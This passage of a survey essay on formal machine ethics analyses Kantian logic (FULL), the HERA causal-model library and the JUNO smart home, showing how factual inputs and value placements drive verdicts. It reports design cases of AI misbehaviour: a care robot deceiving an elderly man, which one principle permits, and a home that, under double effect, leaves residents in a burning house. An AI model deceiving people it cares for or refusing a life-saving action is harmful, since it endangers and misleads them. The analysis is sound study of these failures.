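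Karli wills her maxim, so by R5 and R3 she wills that she makes a false promise. B3 then implies that nobody believes promises, and B2 implies that her promise doesn't get her the money. But R6 implies that her promise does get her the money. R2 rules out willing both, so the maxim is forbidden. This derivation uses neither B1 nor the universal law, which is why removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged.

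Kant's argument was supposed to depend on what would happen if everyone made false promises. With B3 in the knowledge base, even a single false promise can never work, so universalizing it makes no difference. The verdict "forbidden" is presumably right, but the argument for it is unsound.

B3 can also produce a wrong verdict. Suppose someone adds the true report that Bob once made a false promise to Ann. By B3, nobody believes any promise to repay, and by B2, no such promise gets anyone travel money. Consider an honest Karli, who asks Jan for a loan and intends to repay it. By R6 she wills that her promise gets her the money. The knowledge base implies that it doesn't, and by R3 she wills that too, because whatever follows from the knowledge base alone also follows from it together with anything she wills. She therefore wills a contradiction, and the logic forbids honest promising.

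Read exactly as printed, B2 covers ordinary promises but not false ones, so Bob's lie makes the honest promise forbidden and leaves the false one permitted.

An auditor who investigated the new verdict by checking the latest entry would find that Bob did lie to Ann. The false fact is B3, which was already in the knowledge base and had seemed to give the right answer.

### A surgeon and a worried husband

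R3 can cause problems even when every fact is true. Olson argues that FULL permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient, since cutting would still save lives if everyone did it for that purpose. The paper doesn't state this maxim formally, but a natural version is For(Karli cuts Jan, Jan's life is saved). Because Jan appears in the purpose, "Jan" becomes "every person", and the universal law is that whoever wills that a person's life is saved cuts that person.

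Now suppose the knowledge base records that Jan's husband wants her to live and is not cutting her. That record makes the universal law false in the knowledge base. By R3, Karli then wills the law's denial along with the law. R2 rules this out, so the operation is forbidden. The same happens to any maxim if the knowledge base contains one person who has the purpose and doesn't do the act.

This happens because R3 carries every recorded fact into the imagined world, including facts about how people behave now, which universalizing is meant to change. R3 could instead carry over only causal rules and facts about what people want. All three of Olson's proofs would still work, because they use only facts of those kinds. The husband and Bob's lie would no longer matter. Karli's own false promise would still produce its early contradiction, because that contradiction follows from her maxim and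 B3.

### Practices that survive some lies

Olson recognizes part of the difficulty. Practices such as promising survive occasional breaches, and the standard quantifiers "every" and "some" can't express this, so Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Powers made the point earlier in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), which discusses three ways to read Kant's test for machines: as a plain consistency check, as common-sense practical reasoning, or as a kind of belief revision. The second draws on nonmonotonic logic, in which a general rule can hold despite exceptions.

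A better B3 might be "people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are honest". A single lie, whether Karli's or Bob's, would then not stop people from believing promises. But the proof would need more than B1, because the universal law covers only people who want travel money, and people who borrow for rent or medicine may stay honest. Karli's false promise would be permitted if travelers take out a small share of loans, since most promises would remain honest even under the universal law, and forbidden if they take out a large share. The verdict would then depend on travelers' share of loans, which a researcher could at least estimate from records, and on how much dishonesty lenders tolerate.

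One can avoid the statistic by describing Karli's purpose more broadly, as getting money rather than *travel* money. The universal law would then cover nearly all borrowers. But nothing in FULL determines which description is right.

### How to describe the act

Olson assumes that someone has already formulated the maxim and calls this "a sincere limitation". If Jan's murder were described as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the description would be true, but the maxim might pass.

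Adding the fact that destroying Jan's cells *is* murdering Jan fixes this for some wordings of the maxim but not others. If the act is "destroy the cells of Jan", Jan's name appears in both the act and the purpose, so the universal law has everyone destroy the cells of their own rival. With the extra fact, the maxim fails as before. If the act is "destroy c", where c is a label for that same collection of cells, the label appears only in the act, so it becomes "some" in the universal law. Job seekers then only have to destroy some collection of cells, which they could do by washing their hands. Nobody has to murder Karli, and the maxim passes. Both descriptions are accurate and refer to the same act.

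The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the general objection in 1958, when she wrote that Kant's rule about maxims is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, recounts Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man, by moving his arm up and down, pumps water into a cistern and so poisons the people in a villa, who are war criminals. All of these descriptions of his action are true, but they differ in moral significance. O'Neill replies that the problem affects nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian one that Anscombe preferred.

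Leaving out circumstances, as FULL does, can make the problem worse. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it is not wrong if the pain is a statutory punishment for an offense. It is wrong again if the person was unjustly convicted. FULL's maxims have no separate place for such circumstances, so they would have to be included in the name of the act, such as "punish a justly convicted person". The word "justly" is a moral term, and naming acts this way also allows the tailoring that Olson wanted to avoid.

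Kantians have tried to explain how people find the right description. Barbara Herman proposes "rules of moral salience", which people typically learn in childhood and which help them notice features such as danger or deception. She says these are not moral rules and create no duties. A reasoner like FULL would have to apply them before the test, as a filter that rejects "destroys a collection of cells" and accepts "kills a person". O'Neill asks how much Kant's principle would then contribute. If the filter already counts killing as morally important and cells as unimportant, it contains a good deal of moral knowledge, whatever one calls it. Vaccarino Bremner objects on textual grounds that Kant doesn't appear to have had such rules in mind in the passage on which Herman bases them.

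Another answer is that a maxim is the principle on which a particular person acts, not just any true description of the behavior. Vaccarino Bremner quotes an early work in which O'Neill held that one can identify a maxim only by referring to a person, and so to a place and time. This answer handles the case of the cells well, because Karli means to get rid of Jan and has no interest in the cells as such. Her intention is a psychological fact, so it looks like the kind of non-moral input that Olson wants.

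It works less well when someone sincerely misses what matters. A teacher may see two children bullying a third, mistake it for teasing, and decide to laugh it off. In later work O'Neill treats noticing the bullying as ethically important but separate from deciding what to do about it. Vaccarino Bremner objects that the two are hard to separate, because judging that something is bullying rather than teasing already suggests that one should step in. A program that received "the children are teasing him" would have the wrong description of the case before its test began.

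Olson accepts that choosing descriptions probably still takes moral judgment, and that FULL reduces the need for human intuition but may not remove it. Sanwoolu (2025) suggests using transformer models, the kind of network behind current chatbots, for this task. They would form context-sensitive maxims for Kant's test. People's moral judgments would then enter through the models' training text.

### Whether the facts themselves are moral

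Even with the description settled, some words in the background facts seem to carry a moral judgment. "Murder" normally means a wrongful or unlawful killing, so a critic could say that the input already contained the verdict.

For this word, the criticism mostly fails. In FULL, "murder" is only a label, and the proof still works if "kill" replaces it everywhere. The facts remain just as plausible, since killing a rival secures the job only if nobody kills you. "Makes a false promise" could similarly become "says 'I will repay you' without intending to". The philosopher R. M. Hare recommended something like this in *The Language of Morals* (the passage is reproduced in Peped's *Extract 6*). He advises people to keep value words in the moral principle and to state the facts of the case as factually as they can, though he admits that avoiding every word with a possible evaluative meaning would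 be "well-nigh impossible".

"Help" is harder to replace, because whether buying an alcoholic a drink helps him depends partly on what is good for him. If "feeds, nurses or treats" replaced it, it would still be true that everyone needs this from somebody. But Karli's maxim was to never *help* anyone, so someone must decide that feeding, nursing and treating count as the help it rules out. If the maxim changes too, the proof establishes only a duty to feed, nurse or treat someone.

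Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick because they both describe and evaluate, while thin words like "good" and "wrong" do almost nothing but evaluate. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that the description and evaluation in a thick word can't be separated. A historian can call a king cruel simply to explain a rebellion, but to use the word well the historian must be able to take up, at least in imagination, the evaluative point of view behind it. Hare seems to suggest that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causing to suffer deeply". Putnam replies that surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel, and that someone who deliberately corrupts a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. He adds that "suffering" and "deeply"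 also carry evaluation.

On Putnam's view, the knowledge base entry "this treatment is cruel" contains a value judgment, even if it is stored in a file labeled "facts". Two reviewers could agree about every injury and dose and still disagree about whether the treatment is cruel.

Philippa Foot thought that a thick word can follow from a plain description. For example, anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. A designer could write that into the knowledge base as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a common reply, using the word "lewd". If every overt sexual display is lewd, and whatever is lewd is bad in a way, then anyone who reports such a display has to condemn it. But people can consistently report one and see nothing wrong with it. A designer who defined "lewd" this way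 would therefore be adding a claim of sexual morality to the knowledge base. The deletion test would show that a verdict depended on the definition, but not that the definition was a moral claim.

Many philosophers still defend the separation of description and evaluation. Their opponents rely on John McDowell's argument that an outsider who didn't grasp a word's evaluative point could not learn to apply it to new cases as insiders do. If so, no purely descriptive phrase the outsider could grasp covers exactly the same cases. Defenders answer that a word's descriptive and evaluative parts can be distinct even without such a phrase. Stephan Burton, for instance, analyzes a thick word as "bad in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. "Selfish" would then mean roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance of putting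 oneself first is bad in that way, so the description alone doesn't determine when the word applies.

This may rescue the distinction between fact and value, but it does little to help someone filling a knowledge base. To enter "selfish" as a plain fact, that person would need a descriptive test that picks out selfish acts, and on Burton's analysis the word's meaning doesn't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open that a purely descriptive match might exist anyway and could be discovered by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Nobody has found one for "cruel", and the same probably goes for "help". Until someone does, whoever enters "Karli helped Jan" will sometimes have to decide what is good for Jan.

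## Causal models written by hand: the HERA system

In Singh's and Olson's systems, facts about cause and effect are ordinary premises. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel gave these facts their own structure in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that represents a situation as a small causal model, written by a person, and checks several moral principles against it. Since every principle uses the same model, one can change a single fact and see which verdicts change.

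Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for including several principles. More people may accept an action if several principles permit it. If the principles give different verdicts, a robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral outlooks. The group built IMMANUEL, a robot that uses HERA to discuss dilemmas with people and explain its verdicts.

### What a model contains

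In one of the paper's examples, a boat is about to sink because it is overloaded. If the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, that person dies and the other three passengers live. If the crew does nothing, all four drown. HERA stores this as a "causal agency model" with the following parts.

| Part | What it holds | In the boat example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent can do; each option has exactly one action | Throw the heaviest person overboard; refrain |
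| Consequences | Statements that end up true or false | The boat sinks; the heaviest person dies; the other three die |
| Structural equations | A rule for each consequence that makes it true or false | See below |
| Intentions | What the agent aims at with each action | By throwing: that the other three don't die |
| Utilities | Whole numbers for how good or bad things are | Heaviest person dies −1, lives +1; other three die −3, live +3 |

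The structural equations hold the causal facts. If ":=" means "is true exactly when", the boat has three of them:

- The boat sinks := the crew doesn't throw the heaviest person overboard.
- The heaviest person dies := the crew throws them overboard, or the boat sinks.
- The other three die := the boat sinks.

The equations cannot form a loop, in which two consequences depend on each other. Without loops, HERA can always work out every consequence from the chosen action.

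HERA also determines what caused what, using a *but-for* test. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test, HERA forces the supposed cause to be false, ignores any equation for it, and recalculates the rest. Suppose the crew throws the heaviest person overboard to drown, and the other three survive. If HERA forces "throw" to be false, the boat sinks and the other three die, so throwing caused their survival. But the heaviest person also dies in this recalculation, so by the but-for test, throwing them overboard did not cause their death.

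### Three principles

The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility.

The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative dominates it. An alternative dominates if it keeps everything good about the action, adds nothing bad, and improves on it in at least one respect. The principle doesn't weigh one person's loss against another's gain, so it often permits several options.

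The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, accepts harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to a good end. In HERA, it permits an action if five conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the act causes add up to more than zero.

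The paper illustrates the rule about means with a care robot that wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has utility −1 and his health +5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. Double effect forbids it, because the robot uses the false belief to make him healthy.

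### The boat as published

If the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, the total is −1 + 3 = +2. If it refrains, the total is −1 − 3 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits throwing and forbids refraining.

The Pareto principle gives the same verdict. The heaviest person dies either way, so throwing that person makes nobody worse off and saves three people. This is the only one of the paper's three dilemmas in which the Pareto principle forbids doing nothing.

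Double effect also permits throwing. The crew intends only to save the three, and the heaviest person's death is not the means of saving them, since the boat would stay afloat without that person's weight even if that person survived in the water. Throwing causes only one consequence with a nonzero utility, the survival of the three, which counts +3.

The paper is less clear about how double effect applies to refraining. Its summary table marks every case of refraining "not applicable" because refraining causes nothing, but its text calls refraining permissible in the lying example and in the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Read literally, the five conditions would forbid refraining, since an agent who only intends to do nothing intends nothing good. The comparison below therefore gives double-effect verdicts only on throwing.

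### Changing one fact at a time

Lindner and colleagues analyze only the published version of the boat case. The variations here are new. Each changes one fact in that version and reapplies the paper's definitions.

| Fact in the model | Total if the crew throws / refrains | Utilitarian principle permits | Pareto principle permits | Double effect on throwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | +2 / −4 | throwing | throwing | permitted |
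| The model omits that the heaviest person would drown with the boat | +2 / −2 | throwing | both | permitted |
| The other three survive only if the heaviest person dies | +2 / −4 | throwing | throwing | forbidden |
| The crew also wants the heaviest person dead | +2 / −4 | throwing | throwing | forbidden |
| The boat was never going to sink | +2 / +4 | refraining | refraining | forbidden |
| The crew could throw cargo overboard instead | +2 / −4 (cargo: +4) | throwing cargo | throwing cargo | permitted |

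Suppose the modeler forgets that the heaviest person is on the boat too, and writes only "the heaviest person dies := the crew throws them overboard". Refraining now seems to save that person, so neither option dominates the other, and the Pareto principle permits both. A robot that used this principle could let all four people drown because half of one equation was missing. The utilitarian verdict stays the same, but it now depends on the value given to the heaviest person's life, and would flip if that value were above 3. In the published version, that value cannot affect the comparison, because the heaviest person dies in both options.

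To make the other three people's survival depend on the heaviest person's death, the modeller has to change the equation for those three: they die if the boat sinks *or* if the heaviest person lives. (Perhaps anyone who went into the water alive would climb back in and tip the others out.) The more obvious equation, "the boat sinks unless the heaviest person dies", would create a loop, because that person's death already depends on whether the boat sinks. Everyone's fate is the same as in the published version, so the utilitarian and Pareto verdicts don't change. Double effect now forbids throwing the heaviest person overboard, because that person's death has become the means of saving the other three.

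This last verdict depends on how one reads the rule about means. The published definition opens with a list of the consequences the action causes. If the rule covers only those, double effect still permits throwing, since by the but-for test throwing didn't cause the death. When Dennis and Fisher restate the rule for their own version of HERA, they apply it to any bad consequence, and the table uses their reading. If the model omitted the drowning as well, throwing would count as the cause of death, and double effect would forbid it on both readings.

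If the crew holds a grudge against the heaviest person and intends that person's death, adding this intention to the model also changes only the double-effect verdict. What the crew intends is probably harder to check than the boat's load.

If the boat is sound, throwing someone overboard kills one person and saves nobody, and all three principles forbid it. But if the crew wrongly believes that the boat is sinking and enters the published model, all three principles permit it. Their agreement is not evidence that the boat is sinking, because all three verdicts rest on the same equation.

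Suppose the boat carries enough cargo to make up the excess weight. The utilitarian and Pareto principles then forbid throwing the person overboard, because throwing the cargo saves everyone. Double effect still permits throwing the person, because HERA's version of that principle compares an action only with not doing it, and the boat sinks if the crew throws neither the person nor the cargo. So an incomplete list of actions can produce wrong verdicts under the utilitarian and Pareto principles, and double effect may give a bad verdict even when the list is complete.

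The principles are therefore sensitive to different factual errors. The utilitarian principle depends on totals, so an error that leaves their ranking unchanged does not affect its verdict. The Pareto principle depends on who fares better or worse under each option. Double effect depends on causal routes and intentions. A model can misstate these and still predict every outcome correctly, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual outcomes would not find the error.

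Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), describe related differences in general terms. They object that most formal versions of moral principles rest solely on their authors' intuitions, and they propose 15 properties for comparing principles. One is "consequential equivalence", under which two plans that end in the same state must get the same verdict. Another is "independence", under which a plan's verdict doesn't depend on which alternatives are available. They apply these properties to five consequentialist principles but not to double effect. Judging by the boat example, double effect seems to have independence but not consequential equivalence. A designer could use such properties to predict which facts need the most careful checking under a given principle.

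### Someone who would have died anyway

The but-for test gives odd results when a harm has a backup cause. HERA also includes a do-no-harm principle, which forbids an action if it causes anything bad. In the published model, this principle permits throwing the heaviest person overboard, because that person would have drowned anyway.

Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, argue that machine ethics needs a better account of such cases, which lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination. In one of their examples, a factory that makes speakers discharges enough waste to leave a village without drinking water. A few hours later, a medicine factory discharges enough to have done the same. Without the speaker factory, the village would still have lost its water, so the but-for test does not count that factory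 as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues count it as the cause because its waste took effect first. If both factories discharge at the same moment, they count both as causes.

They formalize an alternative called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it. Being thrown into the sea is enough to kill the heaviest person, and the sinking that would otherwise have killed them never happens, so throwing causes the death under this test. The do-no-harm principle would then forbid throwing, while double effect would still permit it in the published case, since −1 + 3 is above zero and the death remains a side effect. The test would also settle the disputed row of the table, because both readings of the rule about means forbid throwing once it counts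 as the cause of death.

The causal test is thus another input that people choose. Their choice isn't a fact about any particular boat, and checking the equations wouldn't reveal it.

Despite this problem, Sarmiento and colleagues count HERA among the few systems that have a real mechanism for causation. Other systems take shortcuts. Some build the deaths directly into the action, which makes pulling a lever equivalent to shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, such a system attributes the death to the person at the lever.

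### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a way for HERA to explain its verdicts. Their main example is a trolley problem with one person on each track. A bystander can let the trolley kill person 1 or pull a lever so that it kills person 2. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever and permits doing nothing.

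HERA can extract three kinds of reason from the logical formula for a principle:

- A **sufficient reason** is a smallest set of true statements that guarantees the verdict. For refraining, one such set is that it doesn't cause person 1's death and doesn't cause person 2's survival.
- A **necessary reason** is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different. One for refraining is that it doesn't cause person 1's death.
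- A **necessary part of a sufficient reason** belongs to both. HERA can then give a short explanation: refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the death of person 1.

The short explanation isn't always available. If pulling the lever killed two people, each death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The deletion test has the same problem when two facts each suffice for a verdict. Extracting reasons under double effect was also slow. It took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for the trolley case with one person on each track, because the method lists every minimal set and there can be exponentially many.

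The main limitation for someone looking for a false fact is that the reasons are statements such as "this action causes that death" and "that death is bad", without the structural equations behind them. In the published boat model, one of the reasons under do-no-harm should be that throwing doesn't cause the heaviest person's death. This would probably startle a crew member, which is useful, but they would still have to work out that it rests on a prediction that the boat will sink. Running the deletion test on the equations themselves would lead to that prediction more directly.

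Lindner and Möllney also show that modelers can get different verdicts from the same principle. Textbooks often claim that deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results, forbids pulling the lever. HERA's deontological principle permits it because pulling it has a neutral value in the model. A modeler who thinks that pulling the lever is the same as killing can give it a negative value and get the textbook answer.

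### Uncertain values: cake or death

So far, the robot has known the value of every consequence. Lindner and colleagues relax this assumption with *doxastic* (belief-based) models, which are sets of causal agency models, each with a probability. The robot's degree of belief that an action is permissible is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which the chosen principle permits it.

Their example is the "cake or death" problem, which Stuart Armstrong introduced. A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and it doesn't know which of these humans value. There are four models: cakes and deaths are both bad, only cakes are good, only deaths are good, or both are good. A cake counts +1 or −1, and the three deaths count +3 or −3. Each model starts with probability 0.25.

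The robot learns by watching people praise or condemn things. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemning. When someone praises a cake, the probability of each of the two models in which cakes are good rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and the probability of each of the other two falls to 0.10. When someone then condemns a death, the probability of the model in which only cakes are good rises to 0.64. The table shows how this changes the robot's belief that each action is permissible.

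| Principle | Action | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise for the cake makes no difference under the utilitarian principle, because the robot has no information about killing yet and, as far as it knows, killing might be better. Under the principle of double effect, knowing that the cake is good is enough.

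All four models contain the same causal facts: killing produces deaths, and baking produces a cake. If the cake contained peanuts and one of the three people were allergic to them, the robot could repeatedly observe people praising cakes without learning of the danger. The example covers only uncertainty about values, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

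The definition itself would allow the models in the set to have different equations. Suppose the robot gives probability *p* to the published boat model and 1 − *p* to one in which the boat was never going to sink. Throwing is permissible under all three principles in the published model and impermissible under all three in the other, so the robot's belief that throwing is permissible is *p*. This belief doesn't take into account how many people would die. Throwing causes one death for certain, and refraining leads to four deaths with probability *p*, so throwing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever *p* is above 0.25. At *p* = 0.3, the robot would be 70% sure that throwing is impermissible, yet refraining would lead to 1.2 deaths on average. Covering uncertain causes would therefore also require a rule for acting on a belief in permissibility, which the paper's definition does not provide.

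### Who writes the model

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to engineer causal models is a limitation of their work. They hope robots will eventually learn the models by observing actions or talking with people. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, raises the same concern and adds that an agent cannot modify its causal graph when it encounters new information or a new environment. If the boat stopped taking on water, for example, someone would have to rewrite the equation.

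A later extension of HERA, in Bentzen and Lindner's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2017), makes this easier by adding background variables for conditions that the agent doesn't control. In their example, pressing a switch turns on the light only if the bulb isn't broken. The boat's equation could similarly become "the boat sinks := it is overloaded and the crew doesn't throw the heaviest person overboard". The original format hides the overloading in the equation for sinking, but here it would be a separate background fact that someone could check, date or correct without changing the equations.

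Their principle, Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, also depends on facts about intentions. For example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The principle forbids this because Bob is using Alice to please Celia. If the modeler adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the principle permits the gift, even though the flowers and everyone's reactions are the same in both models.

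### Reasoning with uncertain facts

A robot that knows it might be wrong about a fact can sometimes check it. In *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021) build this into the logic. The situation calculus describes the world as a series of situations, each resulting from an action in the one before. The epistemic version adds a relation for what the agent knows, which picks out the situations that are "accessible" at any point, meaning those the agent might be in for all it knows.

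Pagnucco and colleagues' poster illustrates this with a self-driving car that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight, which certainly kills one person, or swerve into a side road that it doesn't know two people are crossing. It can also look left before choosing. Looking rules out the accessible situations that conflict with what the car detects, and it would then presumably go straight, since one death is fewer than two. The boat model gives the crew no comparable action for checking whether the boat is really sinking.

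People still have to write the car's initial state of knowledge, the effects of its actions and a function that scores each outcome. The method therefore handles uncertainty only about facts they thought to include. If they forget that there might be people on the side road, the model gives the car no reason to look there.

Often nobody can check in time, and the robot has only probabilities. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) use a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The program evaluates a choice as if looking back on it from the end of each possible outcome. An outcome counts against the choice if another action could have led to something better *and* was the better choice given the information available beforehand. For example, someone who turns down an apple for a coin toss that could win a holiday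 in Hawaii has no reason to blame themselves if they lose.

The test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has data showing that all the other students borrowed a particular book. Recommending it would help the student but would misuse the others' data. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out. Recommending the book therefore gives a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% chance of passing, compared with 30% if the system does not recommend it.

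If passing is worth +1 and nothing else matters, the program recommends the book. If discovery by the other students counts −5, the expected value of recommending falls to 0.54 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for keeping quiet, and the verdict flips. If the guessed chance of discovery were 4% instead of 5%, recommending would be worth 0.34, and the program would recommend the book again. The break-even point is 4.8%.

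The program also accepts verbal estimates, using a scale that Sherman Kent drew up after studying how intelligence reports express probability. On this scale, "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 points. That range includes the break-even point, so a librarian who gave this estimate would not have settled the verdict. With a strict rule against misusing data, the program keeps quiet whatever the chance of discovery, but it also ignores how much the book would help.

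Kolker and colleagues assume that someone supplies the possible outcomes. Hansson suggests searching for the most probable outcomes that would be hardest to defend morally. This is sensible advice for a person writing the list, but Kolker and colleagues' program doesn't do this search.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, outline a broader framework that assigns probabilities both to the facts of a situation and to which moral priorities apply. The program would choose the action with the highest expected utility. One definition needs repair because it requires the probabilities of the different circumstances to add up to 1, as if exactly one of them could apply. But two of the paper's examples, that a patient is in critical condition and that the patient has a history of heart disease, can both be true. If the program became certain of the critical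 condition, it would have to give the heart disease a probability of zero. The paper also mentions Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other and could handle the two conditions correctly.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) extend hypothetical retrospection from single actions to plans with several steps. They note that earlier methods for judging plans, including Lindner's, assume that the outcome of every action is certain. Their planner searches for plans that no other plan beats on every consideration, then compares them by looking back from each possible ending. It can combine several moral theories, with or without ranking them.

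In the example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. In the simplest version, new insulin arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits. His chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.50 if he steals, so a utilitarian would steal. This verdict is fairly robust, since Carla's risk would have to rise from 25% to 59% before waiting became better. An absolute rule against stealing forbids the theft whatever the probabilities are.

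The estimate of Hal's own risk is less reliable. For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues use a longer version of the story in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and each step lasts ten minutes. The chance of dying is still 60% per step, so Hal's chance of surviving a 20-step wait is about one in 90 million. The 60% is evidently a placeholder, since it applies to an hour in one version and to ten minutes in the other. Before anyone used the planner for a real patient, a doctor would have to say how long that patient could safely go without insulin.

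## A smart home whose users set the values

HERA's developers later worked with the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher to put a HERA reasoner in charge of a simulated smart home. The home can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate its residents. When the reasoner used the principle of double effect, it would not evacuate anyone in a fire. The cause was a penalty of 1 among its values, not an error in its causal rules.

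### The home that would not evacuate

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a talk from 2021, gave the home's values. People being safe counts +10, the lights being on −1 and people leaving the house −1. Being able to see counts 0 or +2, depending on the context. The causal rules are common sense:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
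- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.
- A fire puts danger in the house.

Suppose a fire starts by day, and being able to see counts 0.

1. The home attempts an evacuation. It is light, so people can see, and they leave.
2. They are now safe. The total is 10 − 1 = +9, compared with 0 for doing nothing.
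3. HERA's but-for test forces "people leave the house" to be false. The fire is still burning, so people are no longer safe. Leaving therefore caused their safety.
4. Leaving has a negative value and safety a positive one, so something bad is the means to something good. Double effect forbids the evacuation.

A utilitarian home would evacuate. Under the doctrine of double effect, raising the value of safety to a million wouldn't change the verdict, because the rule about means depends only on which values are negative.

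Doing nothing also fails the principle of double effect, since it aims at nothing good. But JUNO, the program that runs the home, does nothing by default when no action is permissible, so everyone stays in the burning house.

Assigning a negative utility to leaving makes sense on an ordinary day. Without it, a utilitarian home would rank evacuating people no lower than not disturbing them. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues therefore keep this value as a default in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021) and set it to 0 when there is a fire. This change permits the daytime evacuation, but at night the home also has to turn on the lights so that people can see to leave. Turning on the lights has a utility of −1, so it is now the bad means.

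Dennis and Fisher describe this night-time failure in their 2024 paper, using a model with no cost for leaving. They report that JUNO's designers could not agree on a fix. They now lean toward attaching the −1 to the electricity the lights consume, which doesn't help anyone escape. The table shows the result of each repair, assuming the home intends people's safety and being able to see counts as 0.

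| Fire | Values besides safety | Total if the home evacuates | Bad means | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | Leaving −1 | +9 | Leaving | forbidden |
| By day | Leaving 0 | +10 | None | permitted |
| At night | Leaving 0, lights −1 | +9 | Lights | forbidden |
| At night | Leaving 0, lights 0, electricity −1 | +9 | None | permitted |

The last repair works only if someone adds safety to the 2024 model's list of intended consequences, because double effect requires the agent to intend something good. The model lists only two, people leaving the house and the lights being on, and neither has a positive value.

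The same method would work for the −1 attached to leaving. If the modeler moved it to standing outside in the cold, the home could evacuate by day without a special rule for fires. However, a modeler could use this method to excuse almost anything, because the seemingly technical choice of where to attach a negative value can settle the moral question. HERA's care robot is forbidden to lie to Mr. Smith because his false belief is a bad means to his health. If the modeler gave the belief a value of 0 and put the −1 on his later annoyance, the robot would be allowed to lie.

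### Values that change with context

JUNO combines a HERA reasoner with a program that tracks the home's circumstances. Each context has a *guard*, a logical formula that is true when the context applies, and an *update function*, which changes the ethical encoding.

In an example from the 2021 paper, an energy-saving system gives "lights off" the value +1. Poor visibility counts −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night. Every ten minutes, the system checks whether a light is on and turns it off if doing so would give a total above zero. By day the total is +1, since people can see without the light, so it goes off. In the evening the total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night the total is +1 again, and the light goes off. If a faulty clock reported "night" at eight in the evening, the system would turn off the light even if somebody was on the stairs.

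JUNO's updates can change values and who benefits or suffers from what. They can also add goals or background facts, but not remove them. In each cycle, JUNO therefore returns to a default model and applies every update whose guard is true. Otherwise "people can see", which the daytime context adds, would remain in the model after dark.

Several contexts can apply at once, so Dennis and colleagues require them to be consistent. If two guards can both be true, their updates must not give the same consequence different values. Suppose a family adds a winter context in which leaving the house counts −5. The fire context sets that value to 0, and fires can happen in winter, so the two contexts conflict. The check would catch this mistake but not the failure at night, which involves no inconsistency. The fire context changes the value of leaving but includes nothing about the lights.

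The full reasoning cycle has six steps:

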